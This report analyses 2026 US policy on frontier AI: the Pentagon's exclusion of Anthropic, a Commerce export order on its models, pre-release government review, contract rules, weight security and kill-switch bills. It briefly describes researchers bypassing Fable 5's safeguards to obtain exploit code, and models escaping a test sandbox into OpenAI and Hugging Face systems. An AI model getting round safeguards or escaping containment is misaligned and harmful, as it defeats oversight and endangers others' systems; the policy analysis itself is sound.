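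The government's conduct after the designation also makes the fear of sabotage less convincing. Hegseth wanted Anthropic's services for up to six more months, which alone proves little because replacing software takes time and the existing version could not change. Michael's continued efforts to sign a new contract are harder to explain if officials feared sabotage. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

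### Contractors and rival suppliers

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the agreement. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's other business, including its sales to defence contractors. The company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from contractors and other customers linked to the Pentagon.

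The designation did some immediate damage to Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons.

Anthropic's total loss is uncertain. Reuters reported in September that the company put its lost business at billions of dollars. But the earlier forecast assumed that every measure would stay in force, and Lin suspended the broadest ones within a month. The government cited news of the company's growing revenue in April and June as evidence of little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic. However, the section 4713 exclusion was in force throughout those months, so the growth suggests the company could bear a ban limited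 to Pentagon work.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". There are no reliable figures for how much Pentagon work moved from Anthropic to its competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Their employers had gained a customer, but the same law could be used against them if they later refused one of the Pentagon's terms.

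Trade associations objected for similar reasons. Four of them, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the Pentagon had not followed the steps in section 4713. They said it had in effect debarred Anthropic (banned it from government contracts generally) without the hearing that debarment requires. In the California case, contractors' associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

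A company can switch off its access to Claude in a day, but it may not know which parts of its software employees wrote with Claude's help last year. The associations did not estimate the total cost of tracing those parts, and the Pentagon has not published an estimate like those for the Huawei and Chinese chip bans.

The September ruling increased the uncertainty. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling widened the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that did so would give up Claude even where the law allows its use, which is roughly what Hegseth's post had demanded. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic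 Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

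## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and government review before release

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the Commerce Department told the company it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of powerful models before their release. By the end of June, OpenAI was also limiting a new model to customers that officials had approved.

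### From chips to model weights

The Commerce Department acted through an is-informed letter, as it had done with AI chips. In August 2022 it told Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, that the company needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. That October the department published rules that put similar limits on every exporter. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China, and in April 2025 another letter required a licence for one of them, the H20. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would allow sales again.

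The government does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that they often come before a public rule, as the first Nvidia letter did.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to model weights. The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. To reach that threshold, 25,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about four months. The rule did not cover published weights. Foreign customers could also keep using a controlled model over the internet, because the weights stayed where they were.

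The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The letter to Anthropic a year later went further than the rule because it restricted who could use a model as well as who could have a copy.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

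Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* that the administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

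The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to transfer it to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

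The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and a business customer's account does not show the citizenship of everyone who uses it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

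Anthropic also disputed the danger. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. These are the company's own tests, and the government has not published the evidence behind the letter. But if the tests are right, a Chinese company could supply foreign hackers with most of what the order kept from them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

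The government had better reason to worry about the next bypass. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a sufficiently broad bypass would have given the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic was reserving for selected partners. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. However, that risk already existed on 9 June, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

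Other departments did not have to approve the letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for Commerce export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that is-informed letters do not need the same process. He also testified that no interagency review had taken place (S&P Global, 2026). The government can therefore scrutinise a single shipment of chips more closely than it did this order, which disabled two products worldwide.

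When asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to a second letter and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again. The approved organisations were American and operated or defended critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

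Fable 5 remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because it had so few customers that officials could approve them by name.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

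In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick described by DW. It also announced that it would give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly report serious bypasses, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was negotiating while it needed the department's permission to sell its best models, though it might have done much of this anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

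### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

Suppose a Canadian engineer asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a program. A server in Virginia runs the model and sends back text, but the weights never leave the server. Export rules cover goods, software and technology, so the government has to show that the engineer received one of these.

If the engineer is in Chicago, only the deemed-export rule could apply, and it requires a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 does not see its weights, design or source code. The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled object code, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

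If the engineer is in Toronto, only the model's answer crosses the border. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June and that companies rely on them widely. Congress was also considering a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

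The government could respond by citing distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of sending its models huge numbers of questions for this purpose. If enough replies can transfer a model's abilities, officials could argue that selling access amounts to releasing the technology. The object-code rule is a strong objection to this argument, because it allows the transfer of object code even though a recipient could also use that code to copy the technology with enough work. Distillation also takes a great many replies, so it would be a good reason to restrict suspicious bulk users, but it does not make a single answer to one engineer an export.

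Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that a model's reply could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This could apply to some replies from Mythos 5, since the Commerce list already covers certain technology for developing intrusion software. But the argument would cover only those particular replies, while Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items they could help someone make.

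The letter's restrictions were better justified for Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Those who work directly with the weights probably do receive technology, so a licence requirement limited to them and to copies of the weights would have been easier to defend and would have left the public service running.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fits a worldwide ban well. The first is a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The second is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Reuters reported that Commerce had never used this power.

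The 2018 act mentions letters to individual companies as one form of interim control, but only for technologies identified through an interagency process with public notice. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and what evidence would persuade him to lift the controls. Kessler later said that is-informed letters need no interagency review, which may be correct for the first ground but does not settle the question for the second.

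On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority because online access to a model is not a release. It also argued that the order restricted informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most challenges to agency action, so a company generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

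Under the published rules, Legion had the better argument about ordinary users. But the department withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was meant to let officials examine powerful models before release, when changes are easier to make. In May he had called off the signing of an earlier version that asked for up to 90 days' access, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The text that he signed, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

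1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
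4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the model is released to partners. If the partners then had it to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it about six weeks after the government did.

Government testing predated the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with CAISI dating from 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added a secret threshold for coverage, let the NSA decide which models meet it, and gave the government a part in choosing a model's first customers. It concentrates on cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might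 not be covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other weaknesses. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find every risk. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would also give foreign spies an attractive target.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Lutnick claimed such a power when he wrote to Anthropic ten days later. Kessler testified that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination" of models if they did not follow the order's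 procedure.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, it had been showing them to officials for about a month. It had expected it might need to stagger the release. But at the government's request it offered the models to only about 20 companies at first, and officials approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, puts this more mildly, saying that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

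Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because the process kept good tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. The administration cleared that release on 8 July.

OpenAI's tests suggest that the risk was moderate. The strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI judged it below its "Critical" level for cyber risk. The company acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every possible use of a model. Releasing the model to selected defenders first, for a short period, would give them time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers got the same tool. But the benefit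 depends on which 20 companies are chosen, and neither OpenAI nor the government published the selection criteria.

### The unpublished framework

White House officials announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day they went through it with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The threshold for covered models is classified, but the framework itself is not. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official who said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details.

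Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, only a limited number of employees could access the model, which would have to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs.

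The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can switch off a closed model but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an early review would be more useful for an open model. The exclusion may reflect the limits of the government's legal power, since export rules generally do not apply to technology that a company has already published. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had also campaigned against early restrictions on open models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

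The NSA wanted a broad role in the testing. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The secrecy drew objections from both left and right. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. A start-up that does not know what the reviewers look for cannot prepare, and may find out only after paying to train a model. Cybersecurity Dive quoted an official who defended loose rules by saying that even the smartest people do not know where AI is going. Semafor offered a less suspicious explanation for the secrecy, that the government had not yet settled on a method.

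Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to appear weaker on them. That does not explain why they also withheld the deadlines, the rules for choosing trusted partners, and any appeal procedure. NIST publishes the standard that encryption modules must meet, and vendors still have to pass the tests.

Little more about the framework has become public since the autumn. In mid-October it was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share those models with foreign governments. That uncertainty matters to American allies, whose cyber defences suffered when Anthropic switched off its models in June.

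The government has been more open about a separate accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

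On 3 December the White House published dates for these promises. The companies are to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates. The accord covers how companies supervise themselves and does not replace the August framework.

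### Licensing in fact

Critics from different political camps say the government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary system of advance approval in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. But it argued that the export order implicitly threatened every other developer, and that officials then decided who could use GPT-5.6 and when OpenAI could release it to everyone.

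The charge is literally true of Anthropic between 12 and 30 June, when it needed a licence. OpenAI's case is less clear, because no official is known to have threatened the company in June. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to its main competitor, and Kessler confirmed in July that the government could do the same again. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the research centre CSET, called the result a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

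The administration's defenders can reply that cooperation causes little delay. Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 12. A government review can also overlap with a company's own safety tests, so a 30-day review need not delay a release by 30 days.

A rough calculation shows how much pressure a company would feel. Suppose that the review delays a release by *W* days. Skipping it brings a probability *p* of a shutdown lasting *D* days, and each day of shutdown costs *k* times as much as a day of delay. If the review removed the risk of a shutdown, the company would save money by accepting it when

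*p* × *D* × *k* > *W*.

With a full 30-day delay, an 18-day shutdown and even odds, *k* would have to exceed 3.3. That is plausible, because customers who have built a model into their products suffer more from losing it than from waiting for it. If the company's own tests overlapped with all but five days of the review, the threshold would fall to about 0.6. Most companies would then accept the review even if a day of shutdown were no worse than a day of delay, so their cooperation alone would not show that they were coerced.

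This reasoning's weak point is its assumption that a review removes the risk. Anthropic worked with government testers before releasing Fable 5 and still had to withdraw the model three days later. With a formal licence, the company would at least have known what officials had approved and on what grounds they could withdraw approval. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a regular process, and Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

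Secret criteria also make it hard to detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving early access to one party's national committee but not the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not check, because the government does not publish its reasons for choosing partners or a list of those it turns down.

On this evidence, the largest developers of closed models face something close to licensing when a model has strong cyber abilities. The system does not extend to open models, and its legal basis is weak where it depends on treating online access as an export. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a company releasing a covered model without a review and suffering no penalty. No such case seems to be publicly known, though the public might not recognise one because the threshold is classified.

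## Security and contract rules for AI suppliers

No federal law sets a general security standard that AI developers must meet before releasing a model. Developers that sell to the government must meet security standards, but these mostly cover the computers that hold the government's data, not the laboratories where the models are trained. In 2026 members of Congress and outside groups proposed extending the rules to the laboratories and to the release of new models.

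### Approved clouds

Most agencies use AI models over a network, so the service has to run in a cloud that the government has approved. FedRAMP, the approval programme for civilian agencies, has three main levels, based on how much harm a breach could do. The moderate level requires 323 security controls and the high level requires 410. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels.

| Pentagon impact level | Data the cloud may hold |
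|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other data of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled drawings |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including data from unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Top Secret data must be kept on separate networks. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies. Developers often sell through a cloud company like this because it already has the necessary approvals. For approval, an independent assessor tests the service, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A developer that chooses not to take part in this process loses only its government customers.

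Cloud approval protects only the government's copy of a model. The developer trains the model on its own research network and then copies the weights into the approved cloud, so a thief who breaks into the research network gets the same weights.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from. On 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic received notice that the Pentagon had excluded it, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI. The clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose, much like the term Anthropic had refused. It would also bar suppliers from training models on government data. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned that the clause would override a supplier's own commercial terms.

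The draft also required American AI systems, which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". The definition does not make clear whether a model counts as American if a company in Texas adapts it from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen, or if an American developer trains it in a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

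Contractors objected, and GSA published a heavily revised version on 17 June. It applies only to GSA contracts in which a large language model processes government data, and it exempts AI built into common commercial products. The law firm PilieroMazza describes the duties for contractors still covered as "far more detailed and enforceable".

The main dispute is over how far down the supply chain the duties reach. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the duties extend to model developers who never signed the government's contract. Suppose a reseller has a $2 million contract to summarise benefit claims and pays a model developer $200,000 of it. At a 20 per cent margin, the developer makes a profit of $40,000, which is too little to justify changing its data handling or opening its records. A large developer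 might offer a separate government service at a higher price, while a small one might refuse the sale.

GSA can reply that a reseller cannot promise to protect data inside someone else's model unless the developer makes the same promise. That is a good argument for passing the storage and training rules on to developers, but a weaker one for passing on all the other duties. Other disputed points include trade secret protection and a limit on what a supplier pays if the government has to remove its AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

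Comments closed on 3 August. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) explained that GSA could adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or through a deviation from its purchasing regulations, and that a deviation can take effect sooner. Either way, a supplier that refused the clause would lose the GSA contracts it covers but could keep its private customers.

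### Security requirements in the defence acts

The defence act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to regulating AI laboratories. Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI* that Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The framework must address insider threats, tampering and theft. It builds on NIST standards and the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, and it starts with the most capable systems.

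The existing certification protects government information on contractors' networks, and its middle level has 110 requirements. But a commercial model's weights are not usually government information, so a developer could be certified while protecting them poorly. Section 1513 could close this gap if officials apply it to the developer's own network as well as to the Pentagon's copy of the model.

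A developer that refused would lose Pentagon work, and its prime contractors might have to replace its model. The usual objection is cost. RAND, a research organisation, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and warned that very strict rules could limit innovation and keep small firms out. Congress anticipated this objection and required the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). A start-up selling software that spots cracks in aircraft wings should not need the same defences as the developer of a frontier model.

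For fiscal 2027, a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and also a framework for deploying models quickly (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*). The law firm Wiley warned in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* that contractors might share fewer unfinished models with the government if officials reported the models' flaws widely. The proposal includes protection for disclosures, which would reduce this risk if it kept the reports from competitors.

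### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, provides the usual scale for judging a laboratory's defences. It describes 38 ways of attacking a laboratory and sets five security levels. A laboratory reaches a level when it can probably stop an attacker of the corresponding strength.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
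| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

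RAND thought that no laboratory could yet reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. It recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. The dollar figures date from 2024, and an attacker with capable AI agents can now do far more with $10,000.

One common defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second, copying would take nine days and give the company time to notice. But the limit also has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. A service that produces a million words a second sends out about 48 megabits a second, so a thief who hid the weights in that traffic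 would need only about two days.

AI developers' own policies already include protections for model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such protections in the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale, recommending security level 2 for some dangerous abilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to weights. Two months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks, isolated some systems from the internet and restricted which employees could discuss secret projects.

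These accounts come mostly from the companies, and no leading laboratory seems to have a public, independent rating on RAND's scale. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic did not promise to stop the most capable state hackers, or employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. That suggests level 3 at best, since level 3 covers threats from insiders.

A 2026 incident at OpenAI gives further reason for doubt. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models escaped their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Because the models started inside the company, the incident is better evidence about insiders than about foreign hackers. OpenAI now wants governments to require developers, and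 the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control.

Congress could begin with voluntary guidance. A Senate bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, would have the NSA look for weaknesses in leading AI systems and issue guidance against theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Developers could ignore the guidance without legal penalty. Even so, the NSA knows more than any private auditor about how state hackers work, and level 5 depends on that knowledge.

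### Vetting the people

An employee with legitimate access can get past many of these defences. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a notes program and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

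Government clearances would not automatically cover staff at a laboratory like Google's, because building a commercial model does not require classified information. Extending clearances to everyone who trains frontier models would probably require a new law, and it would be slow because each clearance takes months. Non-citizens normally cannot hold a clearance, although the government occasionally grants them limited access.

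A citizenship rule would affect a large part of the workforce. MacroPolo, a research group, studied researchers who wrote top papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures include university researchers and do not show current citizenship. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies.

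The number of researchers affected would depend heavily on whether the rule exempted permanent residents. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 630 came from abroad, in line with MacroPolo's figures. Suppose 190 of those 630 have become citizens, 250 are permanent residents and 190 hold temporary visas. A rule like the deemed-export rule, which exempts permanent residents, would affect 190 people, or 19 per cent of the researchers. A citizens-only rule would affect 440, or 44 per cent. The laboratory could move some of them to work without access to the weights, but it would struggle to replace the rest.

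Excluded researchers who left the country would also take their knowledge with them. The United States revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. Most Chinese AI researchers working in the United States have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked at one in 2025.

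A laboratory that adopts a nationality rule on its own initiative may break the law. American employers generally may not reject permanent residents because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its checks on workers' citizenship went further than export law required.

Companies can also follow a nationality rule without gaining much security. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with clearances entered commands for these engineers, but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice for the Pentagon within days of the report.

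Vetting researchers by what they can access looks better than vetting them by nationality. If only 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers can copy a model's weights, the company can check those 20 thoroughly, monitor what they do and require two of them to approve each transfer. These controls would not stop a researcher from remembering a training method and selling it, but a citizenship rule would not stop an American from doing that either.

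### Bills to stop or license a model

Several members of Congress want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model even if its developer is not a government supplier. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which includes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan released a tougher version in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act, both stronger proposals, followed.

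Under all three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, deals only with shutting models down or slowing them.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would check | Cost of refusing |
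|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Frontier developers | Independent verification organisations | The government could block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, generally for models that used $100 million of computing | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Up to $20 million a day |

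The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers would have less to enforce than those under the other two bills. Private verifiers may also go easy on the developers that pay them. But a regulator could limit this conflict of interest by accrediting the verifiers and reviewing their reports, as the government does with the laboratories that test encryption modules.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which could delay useful models and let an administration favour some companies. The best reply is that officials can already delay models and favour companies informally, as GPT-5.6's limited preview showed. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review of any order restricting a model, and possibly to give itself the power to overturn such orders.

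The SAFE AI Act draft covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a developer may use its best model for research long before selling it. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but officials would have to use them before the testing system was ready.

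The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Based on the revenue threshold and penalty given in *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, the maximum fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company just above the threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, the fine is only about a third of daily revenue, so it might choose to pay and stay online.

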